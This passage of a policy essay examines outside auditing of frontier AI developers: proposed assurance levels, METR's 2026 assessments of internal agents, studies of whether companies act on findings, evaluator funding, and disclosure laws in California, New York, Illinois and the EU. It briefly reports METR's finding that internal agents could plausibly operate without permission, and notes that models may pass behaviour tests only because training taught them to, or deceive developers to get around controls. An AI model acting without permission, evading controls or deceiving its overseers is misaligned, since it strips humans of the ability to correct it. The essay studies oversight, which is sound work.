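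At AAL-3, auditors would monitor the company's computing continuously and could examine anything they liked. They could say that they had seen every major training run and knew how each resulting model had been tested, but they could be wrong if the company had tampered with the monitoring. AAL-4 also covers tampering. Several independent teams would check the hardware and inspect buildings at short notice, and staff could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues compare this with verifying an arms control treaty, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

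Even AAL-4 would not fully prove that a model is below the threshold, because a company can test every model honestly and still fail to elicit the capability. Like Collman and colleagues, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do. A higher assurance level gives outsiders more reason to believe the company's account of its evidence, but the argument from that evidence that the model lacks the capability may still be weak.

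### Why the lower two levels come first

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for every developer whose models are no more than about a year behind the best. AAL-1 is the most rigorous kind of audit anyone had carried out by January 2026, and it improves on a company checking itself. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, which might be defined as those that came within three months of the best available models during the past year. These companies have the newest and least understood models, and AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors don't rely mainly on what the company tells them.

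The baseline is too weak for a claim about internal models, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an AAL-1 audit provides little information about a company as a whole. Even at this level, auditors could ask an executive to sign a dated statement naming the company's most capable internal model. If the company lied, the signed statement would make later discovery of the lie much more damaging, though it would not prove anything by itself.

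In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year if companies agreed on standard methods and on ways to protect their trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Nobody has a reliable way to account for all of a large company's computing power. Auditors also need secure environments where they can test a model without seeing secrets they don't need and without the company seeing their tests. Anthropic and AISI had tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon.

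Some of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that could benefit from demand for audits, such as Apollo Research, the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. This is a reason to treat their dates and prices with caution. It matters less for their argument about access, because a tester who sees only one model can't vouch for the others.

Audit findings at any level also go out of date because developers often change their models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that every finding should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safeguards in place, and should lapse or lose status when one of them changes. For example, a finding that no model had reached a threshold would lapse when the company trained a substantially stronger model.

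### METR's pilot with four developers

In February and March 2026, METR piloted a process with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that was broader than testing a model but well short of a full audit. METR studied the risks from AI agents that these companies used internally. Agents are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of before each public release, which suits claims about internal models because they may never be released publicly.

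Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought (their written step-by-step reasoning). The companies also shared private information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast they were making progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which private information it could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on all four. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started operating without permission on a small scale, but could not have made themselves very hard to stop.

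METR saw internal models, which an AAL-1 audit might not cover, but the assessment period lasted only four weeks. METR presumably also had to trust each company to identify its most capable model.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit its evaluation reports for approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. It made minor edits in response, to correct details or add information.

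The companies could still redact or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. It removed several details that supported its main claims and did not note each removal.

Any company could also have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. The public report covers four companies, and it would have looked the same if a fifth had joined, disliked its private report and left. A company's presence in the public report is therefore partly a sign that it could accept what METR planned to publish.

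METR admitted that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this had shaped its choices. It was one reason METR allowed silent withdrawal and contested relatively few redactions. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although outsiders need such comparisons to decide which developer to trust. METR stood by its conclusions, and nothing in these admissions suggests that they were wrong. But the public report is probably less critical of individual companies than the private ones were.

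### What METR found at Anthropic later in 2026

METR lists a second exercise, which ran from August to October 2026. The results appear to be those METR published on 5 November, which cover only Anthropic.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto what they published. Anthropic could still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

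METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the main finding was that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier.

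Outsiders could therefore learn METR's conclusion and how much of it rested on hidden evidence, but they couldn't check the reasoning. The redactions matter more because METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the public has only METR's interpretation.

METR's companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), comes closer to an outside check on a threshold decision. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Under a cautious framework, a plausible crossing would be enough to require a response. The review came out 113 days after the date it concerned, too late to affect how Anthropic used those models over the summer.

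METR's terms differed even between reports published a few weeks apart. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto or redact it, though Anthropic made no redactions. The review is based solely on the company's internal risk report and describes itself as "relatively lightweight". METR describes the redaction terms at the top of each report, which is useful because readers can't tell from METR's name alone how much its staff saw.

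### Whether developers act on what outsiders find

Testing and audits reduce risk only if someone acts on the findings. In the Belfer Center paper *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that companies do. They collected 449 reports on frontier models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, and they classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might count as a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

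Of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, 154 (86.0%) had no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

This does not prove that companies ignored 154 warnings. A company may fix a problem without announcing it, or include the fix in its next model without crediting anyone. It may have already known about the problem and been working on it, or have replied to the evaluator in private. Companies also had little time to respond to the most recent findings. If they had quietly dealt with half of the 154, the true response rate would be:

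(25 + 77) ÷ 179 = 57%

If they had dealt with none, it would be 14%. Public evidence alone can't show which is closer to the truth. Developers do fix some problems. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which developers addressed problems that AISI and its American counterpart had found before release.

Companies have a weaker case for keeping fixes secret than for keeping test results secret. The study's findings were already public, so in many cases a company could have announced a fix without telling attackers much they didn't know. Evaluators could also repeat the original test on the company's next model, which would be better evidence than an announcement. The Belfer researchers recommend formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as food, drugs and transport.

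Governments did not make up for the companies' silence. The study found documentation that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

### Who pays, who chooses and who can publish

An evaluator that depends on a developer has an incentive to assess it leniently. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers fund some of the outside organisations that help evaluate their models, and that the same few philanthropic, corporate and government funders appear repeatedly.

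METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Its funding comes mainly from donations, which it can't accept from employees of frontier AI companies, and it also has a contract with the European AI Office. But the companies give METR "significant free tokens", or free use of their models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a company withdrew this free access after a harsh report, some of METR's other work would become more expensive.

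Auditing on a larger scale will probably need commercial firms. Brundage and colleagues say auditors' pay should not depend on the result, but they point out that an auditor may still soften its findings to win the next contract. They recommend that auditors avoid relying on one client for much of their income, separate auditing from consulting, and make people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. They also want progress by the end of 2026 towards payment that doesn't come directly from the audited company. One possibility is a levy on all leading developers, with an independent body choosing and paying the auditors.

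Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include independence, and they bar evaluators from holding equity in the company they evaluate. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. To judge Accenture's independence, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic pays it and what other business the two companies do together.

For now, developers usually decide which outsiders, if any, get access to their private models. METR lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models. It produced 12 in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other three concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. METR also sometimes tests other companies' models after release without the companies' help, but it can't test unreleased models that way.

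The blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company would generally have a conflict of interest in auditing it. Anthropic's policy has a similar rule for people who review its risk reports, but friendship doesn't disqualify them.

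Gyges is right that METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, but goes too far in concluding that METR is no meaningful check. Less than two months later, METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic's models were still below a threshold, a criticism Anthropic could not have made of itself as credibly.

An evaluator may also know things it can't disclose. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the access METR needs, but outsiders therefore shouldn't treat METR's silence about a company as a sign that nothing is wrong.

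### What developers and critics want from outside testing

Developers mostly describe outside testing as support for their own assessments. A Frontier Model Forum report on third-party assessments (2025) recommends using them "where appropriate" to confirm a company's evaluations or claims, add an independent method or supply missing expertise. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise describes them as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. It emphasizes the validity of tests and notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. This emphasis is reasonable, because a bad test of an AI agent will mislead people even if the tester is independent.

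In this account, though, the developer makes the claim and decides whether outside testing is appropriate. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own criteria and widen an investigation when they find something worrying. This difference matters for threshold decisions because a tester hired to confirm a score on a biology test may do excellent work without asking why the company chose that test or whether a newer model would score higher.

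In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone is ready to audit the risk of humans losing control of AI. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Companies rarely make structured claims about this risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to determine whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A model may do well on a test of its behaviour simply because its training taught it to pass such tests. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

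This complaint differs from Gyges's, and a more independent evaluator would not resolve it. Even with no ties to Anthropic, METR would have had to interpret ambiguous evidence about how fast the company was speeding up AI research. Publishing more of that evidence would help other researchers find mistakes and improve the methods. It might also help Anthropic's competitors, the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. Sharing the evidence with several competing evaluators would be a reasonable compromise, since they could challenge each other's interpretations without giving the details to rival developers.

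### A comparison with financial auditing

Financial auditors have faced many of the same problems. When the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also been earning large consulting fees from it. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that sets standards for firms that audit listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve.

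| | Auditor of a listed American company | METR's work with AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The company, which publishes the fees | Donors, while companies provide free use of their models |
| Who chooses? | A committee of independent directors | The developer decides whether to take part |
| What if the company withholds important evidence? | The auditor qualifies its opinion or declines to give one | METR can disclose that redactions affected its findings |
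| What if the company ends the work? | It must announce a change of auditor within four business days | In the 2026 pilot, it could leave silently |
| Who checks the auditor? | The PCAOB | No equivalent body |

METR's payment arrangements make it more independent than financial auditors, who are paid by the companies they audit. Financial regulation limits the harm from this conflict of interest through disclosure, inspections and restrictions on auditors' other work. It is also much stricter than current AI practice when a company wants to dismiss an inconvenient auditor. AI developers could adopt similar protections without waiting for a law, by promising to announce when an evaluator's work ends early and to let the evaluator explain why.

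An AI version of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) would be harder to run than the PCAOB itself. PCAOB inspectors can compare an auditor's work with detailed rules on how to prepare and check a company's accounts, but no comparable rules exist for deciding whether a model is below a capability threshold. An inspector of AI audits could check today whether METR had disclosed its conflicts of interest and kept proper records, but would have no agreed standard for deciding whether METR or Anthropic was right about the early warning threshold.

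## Laws and public pledges that require disclosure or audits

METR and other outside evaluators can examine a developer's unreleased models and private records only if the developer agrees. Three American states and the European Union have begun to require some disclosure, and Illinois will also require audits. The White House has instead collected voluntary promises from six companies.

### Three state laws and the EU Code

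California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), most of the law's duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) cover essentially the same companies.

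Developers can sign the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
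| When does it apply? | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Registration from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Published July 2025 |
| What must a developer write? | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and summaries of risk assessments for internal use | The same, with a framework that goes into detail | The same as California, plus an annual audit report by an outsider | A safety framework and a Model Report before release |
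| Who sees it? | The public, except the internal-use summaries, which go to the Office of Emergency Services | The public, except the internal-use summaries, which go to a state office | The public, including a redacted audit report; internal-use summaries go to a state agency | The AI Office; the public gets summaries "as necessary" |
| Does the duty apply before a capability threshold? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
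| Who verifies it? | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely | An auditor hired by the developer | The AI Office and, with exemptions, outside evaluators |
| What can a breach cost? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | For breaching the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws are so similar because New York and Illinois largely copied California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original bill in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed with the legislature on changes to bring it closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

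New York kept some rules that are stricter than California's. A framework in New York must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while one in California must only describe how the developer "approaches" it. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules and consider additional publication requirements.

### What outsiders learn before a threshold

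These duties apply even if a developer decides that its model is below every threshold. Under SB 53, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators no later than the day it releases a model. It must also publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. xAI and Google weakened promises in 2025 without a clear explanation, and the law would now require them to explain the same changes.

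If SB 53 had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, Google could not easily have waited three weeks to publish a model card with no dangerous-capability results. But the law exempts releases made mainly for "developing or evaluating" a model. Google had called the release experimental, so it might have claimed this exemption, although a court might not have accepted that claim for a model anyone could use.

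The state laws require a developer to describe its capability thresholds and the safeguards it will apply if a model reaches one, but they let the developer choose both.

A dangerous model could also fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations that defines a frontier model, because improved training methods let developers produce the same abilities with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can change it.

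Developers don't have to publish a report on models that only their own staff use. Instead, they send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill's disclosure rules covered internal-use assessments, but lawmakers removed them in one of several late changes, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

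A confidential summary is still useful, because an official who reads one every quarter could notice that a company has a much stronger model than the public knows about. But SB 53 doesn't require anyone to check that a summary is accurate, and it gives the office no power to inspect the company.

European officials should learn more, because signatories of the Code send the AI Office a full report before they put a model on the market. They also commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model. According to a copy of the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with simpler ones. This requirement makes it harder for a developer to rely on a few easy tests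 in an inability argument.

The final Code kept its requirement for independent outside evaluation despite discussions about removing it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Under the summary in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it shows either that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, developers may often be able to claim the second exemption.

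### The Illinois audit

The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way yet to verify that a developer is following its framework. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to another California Assembly analysis. The enacted law does not require audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies SB 315 as the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers.

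Under SB 315, the auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read these on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

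This could reveal a good deal about a company that has never reached a threshold. Because the law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, an auditor could find that a company skipped evaluations or that its safety officer had no real authority. But the law has several weaknesses:

- The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Its payment can't depend on the result, and neither can have a "financial interest" in the other, but the law doesn't define that term. It is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer consulting services, as Enron's auditor did.
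- The developer must hire an auditor every year, but the law sets no date for finishing the audit. The 30 days begin only when the report arrives.
- The state receives the redacted report. The law doesn't give officials a right to the full version, so the attorney general may have to decide whether to sue without seeing the most important evidence.
- The auditor checks compliance and doesn't have to judge whether the framework is adequate.

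It is also unclear who will audit the developers. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". Developers have until 2028 to find auditors, which may be enough time for a basic check of documents but probably not for the deeper audits that Brundage and colleagues propose.

### Why vague promises may be safer legally

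All three state laws allow penalties against a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. The penalties give a voluntary promise some legal force, but they also make a precise promise riskier for the developer than a vague one.

Suppose one developer promises to block 99% of dangerous biology requests and blocks 98%, while another promises "appropriate safeguards" and blocks 90%. The first developer's model is safer, but only that developer has clearly broken its framework. Its lawyers could remove the risk of a clear violation by replacing the number with the word "appropriate", but this would not make anyone safer.

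The fine alone gives companies little reason to keep their promises. A large developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of it. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it is 0.002%. A fine that small is unlikely to persuade a company to delay an important model. But a public lawsuit over a broken safety promise could damage a company's reputation and worry its investors. The company could avoid such a lawsuit by keeping its promises, or by not making any that a court could enforce.

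New York is in the best position to prevent vague frameworks. Its office could issue rules defining "in detail", for example by requiring a pass mark, a testing schedule and a named decision-maker for each threshold. A developer could still choose a weak pass mark, but outsiders could see it. In California, the attorney general could argue that a very vague framework isn't a "compliant document", but that argument would be hard to win because the law requires only a description of the developer's approach.

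### Separate frameworks for legal compliance

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written separate frameworks for legal compliance. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

Gallagher describes the compliance framework as significantly thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. In this reading, Anthropic put its detailed promises in the voluntary policy, where the law couldn't enforce them, and gave the state a document that was easy to comply with. An auditor who checked the compliance framework would probably find that Anthropic had complied, but outsiders would learn little from that.

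When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it said its Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to reflect what it considers best practice, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it. It is reasonable to keep some plans voluntary, because a company would hesitate to publish plans it might not achieve if they all became legal duties. Anthropic's safety roadmap, for example, includes research goals that could fail even if the company is careful. But this doesn't explain why the framework had to leave out binding safeguards that Anthropic already had in place and expected to keep.

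SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements outside the compliance document. If Anthropic falsely announced that it had carried out a safeguard in its voluntary policy, the attorney general could sue, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic could still openly withdraw a promise, as it did with its promise to pause. The attorney general might also argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy is itself a framework under the law's broad definition.

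OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said the document shows how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code, while its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI, like Anthropic, can therefore weaken its more ambitious document without changing the one it wrote for regulators.

But the new document also covers harmful manipulation, which isn't one of the Preparedness Framework's three main areas, so the law seems to have broadened what OpenAI puts in writing. To judge either company's compliance framework, an outsider should compare that company's two documents promise by promise and ask why anything is missing from the legal one.

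### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI in August 2026, but there is no sign that it has fined any of them over a safety framework.

In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general seems to have taken no public action, so companies still don't know how a court would interpret an ambiguous promise.

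Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The suit relies on a California law against computer fraud and also cites SB 53. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so private plaintiffs need another law to sue under. California also sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

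These cases may make developers more careful. But they began after something had gone wrong, so they are weak evidence that a state would act against a developer that broke a written promise without causing harm.

SB 53's incident-reporting rules may also leave out near misses, and without those reports the state will struggle to anticipate a serious accident. A developer must report the theft of model weights or loss of control of a model only if it leads to death or injury. An incident that harms nobody must still be reported if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue over whether the Hugging Face break-in qualified.

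### The White House Joint Commitment

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the end of September 2026, after meeting President Trump. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the Seoul commitments, are not among the signatories. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, empower the staff who oversee them, bring in outside assessors and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

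The original agreement had no dates. The companies set some in early December at a meeting with the government's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Can the team stop a release? |
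| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What will the auditor examine, when will it finish, and who will see the result? |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When must the controls work? |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who decides what the minimum is? |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether the company is complying | What happens if the committee finds a failure? |

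None of these promises depends on a model reaching a threshold, so outsiders can start checking them in January. But a company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December, limit the work to a few documents, receive the report two years later and still meet its deadline. Only the roadmap has to be announced, so a company might not name its auditor.

Hiring an auditor will also be stronger evidence for some companies than for others. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR access to internal models earlier in the year, so hiring another outside firm would be a modest step for them. It would be a bigger change for xAI, which stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026. For all six companies, publishing the auditor's name, what it can access and the date of its first report would be much better evidence than just announcing the hire.

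### Who should write the standards

Supporters of company-written standards argue that developers understand their models best and that detailed laws would soon be outdated. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to help by letting companies design their own practices while requiring them to disclose evidence. Governments can use that evidence to check the companies' claims and write better laws later.

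Singer and colleagues don't think SB 53 is enough, and they want California to strengthen its ability to evaluate models, ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Their report discloses that one of its writers has since moved to the California office that receives reports under SB 53, another has moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, has moved to OpenAI.

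The argument for flexibility is persuasive for testing methods. Anthropic's automated tests for AI research became too easy within a few years, so a law that required them would no longer protect anyone. The argument is less persuasive for verification. SB 53 requires companies to disclose information but gives California no routine way to check what they disclose, so the state has mostly trusted them so far.

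Some sceptics of regulation would rely even more on voluntary agreements. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the White House agreement "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. A voluntary agreement can change quickly when the technology does, and the six companies set their first deadlines within about ten weeks. But they could abandon those deadlines just as quickly, and the history of Anthropic's promise to pause suggests that commercial pressure can lead even a careful company to abandon a commitment.

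Gallagher thinks an outside body should write the standards and points to accounting as a model. American companies follow rules written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit that a federal regulator oversees, so auditors can check a company's accounts against rules the company didn't write. Gallagher also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government would decide what results it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. This could keep technical details out of legislation, but the government would have to stop the private bodies from attracting developers by being lenient.

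In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators. Elon Musk suggested that companies test each other's models. Rivals would have the skill and motive to find faults, but also a reason to exaggerate them.

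FINRA has power because American law generally requires brokers to join it and a federal regulator oversees it. A voluntary AI body would lack both advantages, and a developer that disliked a decision could leave. If the largest companies funded the body and chose its leaders, they might write standards they already met. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". These include common measurement standards, ways to tell others about a failed check, and a duty to fix the problems evaluators find.

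An outside body could let developers choose their tests but set rules for how they make and report threshold decisions. For example, it could require them to fix pass marks before testing, state their safety buffers and cover internal models. These rules would go out of date more slowly than a particular biology test, and an auditor could check whether developers follow them. They might also have some legal effect without a new law, because all three states already require frameworks to explain how a developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. That effect could be temporary, because the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The White House did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.
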